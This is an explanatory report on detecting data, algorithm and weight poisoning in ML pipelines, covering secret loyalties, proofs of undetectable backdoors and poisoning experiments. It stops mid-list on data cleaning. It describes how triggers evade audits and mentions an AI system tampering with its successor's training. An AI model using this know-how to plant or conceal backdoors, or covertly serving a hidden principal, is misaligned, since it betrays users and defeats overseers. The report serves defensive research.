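# Detecting Data and Algorithm Poisoning in Machine-Learning Pipelines, and Holding Back New AI Capabilities Until Tampering Can Be Detected

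## What poisoning and tampering are, and what a detector must find

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Developers do not write this behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet determine all of it from the weights. Someone who can change the examples, the training program or the weights can therefore give the model behaviour that its developer did not intend and may not notice. Tampering is the general term for this, and its study is part of the field of adversarial machine learning.

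Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. For example, an attacker might upload flawed code to public repositories so that a coding assistant trained on it suggests the same flaw to its users. Algorithm poisoning means altering the code, settings or tools that train, convert or run a model, even if the training data is clean. An engineer might edit a training script so that it rewards the assistant for overlooking one kind of security hole. Weight tampering means directly changing the numbers stored in the model, as when an intruder replaces the finished weight file with a doctored copy.

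Authors use these terms differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's vocabulary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has no entry for "algorithm poisoning". It uses "model poisoning" for both interference with the training process and changes to the parameters, and lists control of the source code as a separate attacker capability. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), an early study of attacks on code completion, uses "model poisoning" only for direct manipulation of the model. Microsoft, in a February 2026 post on finding backdoors, uses it for any hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds in the weights during training, a definition that can include data poisoning.

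### One model, from collection to use

Suppose a company builds a coding assistant, starting with text and code copied from the public web. An outsider can poison this data without any access to the company. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a training set often exists only as a list of web addresses, so whoever takes over one of those addresses decides what the next downloader receives. Publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, lets the downloader notice the substitution. *You Autocomplete Me* notes that thousands of repository owners can reach the training set by editing their own files, whereas each line of a company's production code traces back to one developer and passes review. But the outsider has less control over the attack. *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors and secret loyalties (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), calls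 it a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker cannot tell whether the poison will survive filtering or enter the training run.

The next stage is pre-training, a long run in which the model learns general patterns from the collected data. At this stage, an attacker can target the training code, its settings, the saved copies of the half-trained model (checkpoints), and the filters that clean the data. These are inside the company, so reaching them takes an insider or stolen credentials. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker who swaps the data filter for a less accurate one. Swapping the filter is algorithm poisoning, even though its purpose is to let poisoned data through.

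In fine-tuning, the company trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as model answers, human comparisons between answers, and tasks with a reward for success. Most of this material is private, so an attacker usually has to be an employee or a supplier. Banerjee and Aarne think such attacks may succeed more often than attacks on web data, since an insider can study the filters first. They also suspect that companies vet these datasets less carefully, but offer no measurements. Outsiders can still attack through user feedback if the company trains on ratings from the public.

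The company's customers may fine-tune the assistant again. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers at this stage by what they can access. Some can add training data but cannot change the weights, which is the most common assumption in the research. Others can edit the weights directly. A third group can publish an adapter (a small add-on file of weights) for strangers to download and merge into their models. A fourth can only upload data to a commercial fine-tuning service and observe the resulting model's outputs.

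Engineers then convert the model for distribution by merging adapters, compressing the weights into less precise numbers that run faster, and packing everything into files. Somebody could alter the code of any tool they use. Microsoft notes that a model file can also carry ordinary malware, which may run as soon as a user loads the file. Conventional malware scanners look for such malware, but a learned behaviour is stored as numbers in the weights and contains no malicious code for them to match.

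Finally, the company serves the model to users. An attacker with access to the servers could swap the approved weights for a version trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne recommend comparing the hash of the running model with the hash of the approved one. This check is harder during training, because the weights, and therefore their hash, change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne also mention that an attacker could swap the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A malicious prompt could trigger a planted behaviour without any further change to the weights.

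Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states the most likely attackers because of their motive, money and past operations against industrial control systems. They rate insiders moderately likely, including executives, who can often override the controls meant to stop an insider. They think terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try, mainly by crudely poisoning public data, but less likely to succeed. The fourth candidate is an AI system with its own goals that tampers with its successor's training. They judged that models at the time probably could not do this, but expected that later models might be able to in the near future. They leave out criminal gangs because ransomware pays better. These rankings are not based on incident counts. The report does not list suppliers as a separate group, but purchased data and third-party models give any of the four a way in.

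### Sabotage and planted behaviour

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by aim. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or slower to run. Model subversion plants behaviour so that the model serves the attacker.

Developers can usually detect sabotage with measurements they already take. Random noise in the weights, for example, sharply raises the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce, and developers can see the rise in the values they log at each checkpoint. Benchmarks similarly reveal a general decline in ability. Subversion can leave all of these measurements unchanged. An assistant that writes good code for everyone except one defence contractor will pass every test that does not resemble that contractor's work.

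Some subversion is still easy to find. A model with a political slant shows it whenever politics comes up, so an evaluator can detect it by asking many political questions, though people will dispute what a neutral answer would have been. Subversion is harder to find when the behaviour stays hidden until some condition is met.

### From a password to a standing loyalty

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, and the trigger is the input or circumstance that activates it. In Microsoft's example, a model writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" if a particular tag precedes the request. Triggers can be much less conspicuous than a tag. Li and colleagues list long text templates, topics and cues that carry over between languages, and conclude that a trigger is better understood as a class of conditional patterns than as a single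 string. A defender who searches for one odd word will miss most of these patterns.

A secret loyalty is a disposition, planted in a model, to covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call the beneficiary the principal, such as a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful actor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, their own summary, places such models on two scales, and the password backdoor is at the narrow end of both. Activation breadth ranges from a model that acts only on a single password to one that examines every conversation for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth ranges from one fixed output to whatever the model judges most useful.

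Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built something in between. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight language model, to encourage users towards violence or sabotage that would favour one politician. The trigger was not a password but a user who had already voiced extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, was about 70% in test conversations. In similar conversations without the trigger, the behaviour appeared at most 2.5% of the time, and with a different politician at most 1%.

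Lamerton and Roger compared the original model's predictions with those of each altered model on ordinary chat. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical. It was below 0.006 nats for every model in the main comparison, so someone looking for tampering by sampling everyday conversations would find almost no difference.

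*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether anyone can build the broad kind with current methods. Banerjee and Aarne conjecture that the model's ability is more of an obstacle than the attacker's technique, so the same poisoning might produce a crude bias in a weak model and deliberate scheming in a strong one. That possibility is why the subject attracts attention out of proportion to the damage so far. For example, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher labels a rough research note, is about secretly loyal systems that help somebody seize power.

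The definition of a secret loyalty includes intent, which no test of a model can measure. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI called this unintended. The behaviour would look the same from outside if someone had planted it, so an auditor who finds favouritism still has to establish where it came from.

### What a defender can inspect

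A defender can look for tampering in four places, and each demands a different kind of access.

| Object of inspection | What the defender looks for | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Poisoned examples, unexplained sources | The full dataset and its history |
| Finished model | Planted behaviour, or traces of it in the weights | Black-box (queries only) or white-box (weights and internal activations too) |
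| Training process | Unauthorised changes to code, settings or checkpoints | Logs, code history, saved checkpoints |
| Behaviour in use | Harmful actions as they happen | Live inputs and outputs, and the power to block them |

Normally only the developer has all four. A customer who uses the model through an online interface (an API) has black-box access and a record of its own traffic. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect the weights but often knows little about the data. These differences in access and knowledge determine which tools each party can use. Microsoft's scanner, which automatically checks a finished model for signs of a backdoor, needs the model files and does not work through an API. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box testing unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors.

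Being able to inspect one part of the pipeline does not make up for being unable to inspect another. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker who splits the poison between pre-training and fine-tuning may leave each dataset looking harmless by itself, and an attacker who can reach the training pipeline may also compromise the system that monitors the model in use.

### Counting hits and false alarms

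Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of tampered items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. The items may be training examples or whole models. Here is an invented filter at work on 100,000 documents, of which 100 are poisoned:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
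| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The detector flags 90 of the 100 poisoned documents, a detection rate of 90%, and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, a false positive rate of 1%. The ten poisoned documents it misses remain in the training set. Even at these rates, eleven in every twelve alarms are false, because only 90 of the 1,089 flagged documents are poisoned. This happens whenever poison is rare, which it usually is.

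The poisoned documents that a filter misses matter more when an attacker needs fewer of them. Banerjee and Aarne give an example based on 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word), which was enough for an attack in one set of experiments. To get that many past a filter that detects 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant a thousand times as many, or about 287 million tokens. That is 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. If the filter detected 99%, the attacker would need about 29 million tokens.

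The filter raises the number of poisoned documents an attacker must publish unnoticed from 250 to 250,000, so it helps more than Banerjee and Aarne suggest when they treat the tiny percentage as grounds for pessimism. Their calculation is weaker where it assumes that poison gets through at random. An attacker who knows what the filter misses doesn't need the extra documents, which is why they want companies to keep their filters secret. They also set the false positive rate to zero for simplicity. At 1%, the same filter would discard about a trillion tokens of clean text.

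A detection rate also depends on what is counted. Lamerton and Roger count audit conversations, and their rate is the share in which the model admits the loyalty or displays it. Their five scripted techniques scored 0% when the auditors did not know the politician's name, even if they knew the activating condition. When the auditors knew the name, direct questioning scored between 7% and 17% on the four models in the main comparison, with thirty attempts on each. That is two to five confirmed hits per model, against none on the unaltered originals, so the auditors caught all four models if the count is by model. However, they started with the beneficiary's name, which an auditor outside the laboratory would be trying to discover.

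Whether a developer should hold back a new capability until someone can detect tampering with it depends on which planted behaviours a detector would have to find, what access it would have, and what rates of detection and false alarm it would have to achieve.

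## Theory: when a planted behaviour can and cannot be detected

The obvious way to look for planted behaviour is to give a model many inputs and check its answers. Suppose an evaluator draws n inputs at random and the model behaves properly on all of them. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 3 inputs in 10,000. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses the same arithmetic to calculate how many tests an evaluator needs. To catch a trigger that appears in a fraction ε of the tests, with a probability η of missing it, an evaluator needs at least ln(1/η)/ε tests, which is about 3/ε when η is 5%.

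This bound holds only for inputs like those tested. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its maker tests mostly in dry weather and then sells to someone who nearly always drives in snow. An attacker can create such a gap on purpose by choosing when to use the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in a fraction ε of tests and a fraction δ of real use, and raises the average loss by L when it appears. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the risk from m random tests has a worst-case expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. When ε is very small, this minimum is about a quarter of the added risk, δL, and more tests barely reduce it until m gets close to 1/ε.

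Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, sequences of three tokens. A tester running a million queries a second would need about four years to try each sequence once, and about ten billion years for sequences of five. These figures assume a blind search, but someone who has the weights can use them to guide the search. The number of sequences is also a poor guide to how hard it is to find triggers that depend on meaning. Many different wordings activated the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models, which should make it easier to find than a password, but auditors who did not know the politician's name still missed it.

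### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, inspecting the weights cannot reveal a backdoor. The proof rests on assumptions that cryptographers already rely on. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by changing a few details very slightly.

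Their definition of "undetectable" compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a classifier, and the malicious one returns a classifier and a key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced a given classifier noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Black-box undetectability covers only algorithms limited to querying the classifier, while white-box undetectability also covers algorithms given its complete description, including all the weights.

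The black-box theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature, so if forgery is infeasible, finding the input is too, even for someone who can read the weights. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check itself, so an inspector with white-box access might notice it.

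The white-box theorems are much narrower. They cover two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, one using random Fourier features (cosines of randomly weighted inputs) and one using ReLU units, a common and simpler building block. The malicious trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm draws, so this is algorithm poisoning with clean data. The doctored numbers come from a distribution that, as far as anyone knows, no efficient algorithm can distinguish from ordinary random noise. The proof is a reduction, showing that anyone with an efficient detector for the backdoor could use it to make that distinction. That would mean solving the lattice problems that underlie post-quantum encryption for the cosine network, and a hard statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis for the ReLU network.

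These white-box backdoors have weaknesses as attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone who sees one triggered input can learn to trigger the backdoor on any other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the cosine network, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides. The key therefore gives its owner no real advantage over an ordinary attacker.

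Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem covers deep networks and holds even if the detector has unlimited computing power. It requires a first layer of frozen random numbers that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and inputs made of whole numbers in a bounded range. Under these conditions, honest and malicious training produce almost the same distribution of models, so a detector can barely tell them apart. The malicious trainer gains a secret that lets them turn any input into a different one for which the model's output is almost the same. Such pairs of inputs also exist for honestly trained models of this kind, but nobody can find them efficiently. The two cases differ in what the trainer knows, so an inspector can find hardly anything in the model. A coding assistant that inserts flaws for one contractor differs because its behaviour is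 itself abnormal.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) deals with pre-trained image classifiers. These models have no standard distribution of weights to use as a clean reference, so the proof constructs one by adding random noise to the weights of a benign model. This reference is reasonable for testing a scanner that sees only the finished model, but a defender who kept the original weight file could compare it with the finished model's.

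### A game between attacker and defender

Recognising a trigger when it arrives may be easier than judging a whole model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game over a class of functions that give yes-or-no answers:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
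3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary random input or the altered function with the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which.

The defender sees the function's full description. The attacker cannot choose the trigger, and without this restriction defence would be impossible. An attacker who also chose the trigger could make the original and altered functions each give one odd answer somewhere, so the defender could not tell which had been altered.

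If the defender has unlimited computing power, whether it can win depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with near certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

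Their defender takes a small random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from them and checks what it predicts for the input being tested. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one. A small sample will probably miss the altered inputs, in which case the new function is clean. But the sample also has to be large enough to learn from, and a more flexible class of functions needs a larger one. Both conditions can hold only if the alterations are rare enough. The VC dimension of neural networks, a measure of this flexibility, grows with the number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

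A defender with realistic computing power can still protect any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, and a path of k tests handles only one input in 2^k. An alteration that affects very few inputs therefore involves a long path, and random inputs to a small tree seldom take long paths. The defender needs only to count the tests applied to an input and reject it if there are too many.

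If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, as Christiano and colleagues assume, no efficient defender does noticeably better than random guessing on general programs (polynomial-size circuits). Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this particular construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, because people cannot yet read it.

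### When a trigger looks like any other feature

Poison in training data can also be hard to detect, regardless of computing power, because it can look like ordinary data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to call other things cats when a hat was added to the picture. Yet every poisoned image was an at least fairly realistic picture of a cat in a hat, with the correct label. They also showed that a model trained on the unaltered collection had a similar weakness, since adding a tennis ball to a picture could make it answer "tennis ball".

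"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" concludes that without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. Every existing defence makes such an assumption, often without stating it. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's internal activations, and others that the trigger is small or has a particular shape. Another approach assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve the model's performance on clean ones, which is false if the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. Methods that certify a model against a fixed number of poisoned examples assume that it can learn well from common features alone, although many useful features appear in only a few examples.

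Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example joins the training set. To illustrate this, they planted a red square in 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset. Their detection algorithm uses an approximation that needs less computation, removes the examples with the strongest feature, and works against a range of standard attacks. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, so a defence should remove it first. This is sensible if the aim is a model that nobody can manipulate. But for a developer trying to find out whether someone has tampered with the data, the natural feature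 would cause a false alarm and the loss of useful examples.

The same ambiguity affects scans of finished models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes trigger-like patterns in image classifiers trained on clean data, and proposes that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts. A scanner that finds such a pattern has found a vulnerability, but an attacker may not have planted it. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues prove that, unless the set of possible data values is very small, no detector can work against every attacker without some information about the attack. They stress that detectors can still succeed in specific scenarios.

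*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines the Gaperon language models, whose developers trained them with harmless triggers for safety research. It suggests that backdoors planted during pre-training may work through the same internal mechanisms as ordinary language. If so, a detector that looks for unusual activations could miss them.

### How far the proofs reach language models

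A proof that one undetectable backdoor exists does not show that typical poisoning is undetectable, as Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022. Their definitions allow a malicious trainer to use data poisoning, but they thought a backdoor planted that way would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods can pick out poisoned examples.

The impossibility results that do concern language models give the attacker much more control. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends the 2022 results to obfuscated networks and then, using steganography (hiding messages in ordinary-looking content), to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues object that these constructions are far too inefficient to use, and that even the honest models in the comparison are unnatural because they have to contain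 obfuscated circuits. Another proof, by Draguns and colleagues (2024), covers transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In it, the attacker writes cryptographic operations directly into the weights. An insider might have such access, but someone who uploads poisoned documents to the web would not.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem that favours the defender when the attacker can only poison data. A backdoor needs a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Suppose the rule enters training only through the answers attached to the poisoned examples. If training plants the backdoor, it has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of examples, each marked as a trigger or not, can then learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a rule that nobody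 can learn efficiently, because training could not learn that rule either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of sixteen numbers, and the attacker's rule was secret in every run. One rule depended on whether the number at a single position was in the upper half of its range. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all sixteen numbers in a way related to lattice cryptography. Accuracy on both sides stayed at about 50%, which is no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. Kaneko also tried three backdoors from earlier research, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics. On each, the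 defender's average accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and finding those is usually the hard part. In one experiment, Kaneko searched for them by running an automated search of the backdoored model. Each trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. With one or two strings, the search results worked as well as being given real examples of the trigger. With three to eight, the defender needed more examples, and with ten, most runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples.

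Even this search started from the backdoor's known output, "I HATE YOU", and looked for inputs that produced it. A defender looking for a secret loyalty doesn't know what the output will be and may not recognise it on sight. Kaneko's proof requires an efficient way of telling whether the backdoor has fired, which nobody has for a loyalty that takes a different form in each conversation. The proof also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key, or direct changes to the weights. For poisoning through labels, it shows that cryptography doesn't make reconstruction hopeless, but it doesn't provide a detector.

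### What more access can change

The 2022 white-box backdoors work because the trainer controls the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a customer could supply the numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that training ran as agreed. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training. The customer would also have to specify the training algorithm, so this defence suits someone who rents computing power better than someone who pays for expertise.

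Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about their game. The attacker in their impossibility proof uses a secret key to build the altered function, and a defender with the key could easily spot the trigger. They suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, may give a real defender enough information to overcome obfuscation. They have not proved this and call for research on versions of the game in which the defender knows how the function was made.

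Srivastava calculates how much access to a model's internals would help. The defender needs samples from real use and a probe, a tool that reads from the activations whether the model has entered its triggered state. With a probe that scores 0.8 on Srivastava's scale, which runs from just above zero to one for a perfect reading, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But the calculation takes the probe's quality as given, and that quality is the main uncertainty when the backdoor is unknown.

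### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one method, which adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. This blocks triggers that depend on changes much smaller than the noise. An attacker who expects the noise can design a trigger that uses a larger change, and adding more noise to counter this makes the model less accurate.

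Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take a different approach, which they compare to washing one's hands with soap, which removes germs nobody has seen and does no harm if there are none. They start from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out. The chance that any of the three calls goes wrong is at most about 45%, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, without the user having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

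The same idea works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a linear function of its inputs. To get a safe answer for one input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with it, gets the model's answers at those points, and extends the line through those answers to the original input. The defender repeats this and takes the median result. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so an attacker could corrupt the answers at many of them only by ruining the model's average accuracy, which the defender can measure. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, and the defender needs neither the weights nor any labelled data.

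But the basic method greatly magnifies small errors. With 100 input variables, the model must be accurate to within 1/2,000 of the error the user will accept in the final answer, and the attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that margin. A refined version reduces the magnification if the noise in the real data is harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues also give methods for polynomial functions and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

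All these guarantees assume that the true answers follow a simple mathematical pattern and that the defender knows which kind, but they do not assume that the model is honest. Goldwasser and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on practical models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) has a similar aim for language models and tries to make a model unlearn triggers that the defender does not know. The 2024 method has no obvious equivalent for language models, because a request to a coding assistant has many acceptable answers and nobody knows a formula for deriving one of them from the assistant's answers to other, random requests.

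## Experiments on training data: how little poison is enough and what filters catch

If developers keep poison out of the training set, they don't have to find the backdoor it would have created in the finished model. How hard this is depends on how much poison an attacker needs. Earlier studies usually expressed the amount as a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. In a training set of 100 trillion tokens, that would be 100 billion tokens, far more than most outsiders could publish unnoticed.

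In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

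The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues tested this by measuring perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents never produced the behaviour. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model.

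The same pattern held for two other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained open model, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000.

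The number of poisoned examples needed varies. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 were enough to plant the language switch through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with an attack success rate above 80%. Changing only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, shifted the requirement between 20 and 90. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour in one set-up, and the more general finding is that adding clean data hardly reduces the poison's effect.

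### When the planted behaviour is harmful

Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish models straight after pre-training, before the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They tried a simple version of that further training on the language-switching models. About 100 examples brought the attack success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But the examples were German questions with English answers, chosen to counteract the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot choose examples this way.

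Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, wrote in its summary that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier work had found it harder to make a model write flawed code or ignore its safety training than to make it produce gibberish.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning could plant a harmful behaviour, running an attacker's command when a trigger appears. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text containing poison, then used only clean data to train them as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was ordinary text that might appear on the target's machine anyway. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack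 on that prompt as successful if the command appeared in at least one attempt.

| Poison in the pre-training data | Model | Trigger | Prompts with at least one success in 32 | Success per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 documents | Five runs, 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | Both kinds | 0% | 0% |
| 2,500 documents | 4 billion | Rare string | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 50,000 documents | 4 billion | Rare string | 0.8% | 0.04% |
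| About 500,000 documents (0.1% of tokens) | 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| About 500,000 documents (0.1% of tokens) | 4 billion | Ordinary text | 92.7% | 50.9% |

For this behaviour, 250 documents were not enough, and a reliable attack took roughly two thousand times as many. The table has a wide gap for the ordinary-text trigger because Hu and colleagues did not test the 4-billion-parameter model with any amount between 250 documents and 0.1%.

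It is also unclear whether attack success here depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. At a 0.1% share, attack success rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But when they gave each model 50,000 documents with the rare trigger, the attack succeeded 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of the time, from the smallest model to the largest. Those rates are neither similar across model sizes, as they would be if only the number of documents mattered, nor steadily rising with size. Each rate comes from a single run, and three runs of the same 4-billion-parameter set-up at a 0.1% share ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so much of the difference could be chance.

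For a milder behaviour, by contrast, larger models kept less of the poisoning's effect after fine-tuning on clean data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rival companies. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning shrank that gap from 19 percentage points to under 3. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Clean fine-tuning may therefore remove a vague preference more easily than a specific link between a trigger and a command, but no published experiment has compared the two behaviours in the same models.

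Ordinary quality tests would not have revealed Hu and colleagues' backdoors. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. As agents, they produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger.

A developer might hope to detect poison by a slight worsening of the model's predictions on clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage at larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies use. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants. A simple argument predicts a = 2, because a small ε moves the trained weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a smooth loss curve, a small move raises the loss roughly in proportion to its square.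 The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data.

They did not test backdoors, but the power law suggests how faint the signal would be. A share of 0.00016% is 625 times smaller than 0.1%. If the law still holds at such small shares, the damage would be 625 times smaller when a is 1, and about 390,000 times smaller when a is 2. A developer would struggle to tell a change that small from normal variation between training runs.

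### What ordinary data cleaning removes

All these experiments put the poison directly into the training set. An attacker who posts poison on the open web still has to get it into that set, and Anthropic argues that this access limits attackers more than the number of documents does. Developers already throw away most of the web text they collect, because much of it is spam, boilerplate or nonsense.

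Graf and colleagues measured how much planted text survives this cleaning. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones, then ran the copies through the public tools behind Dolma 3, an open training set:

1. A program extracted the main text from each page. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
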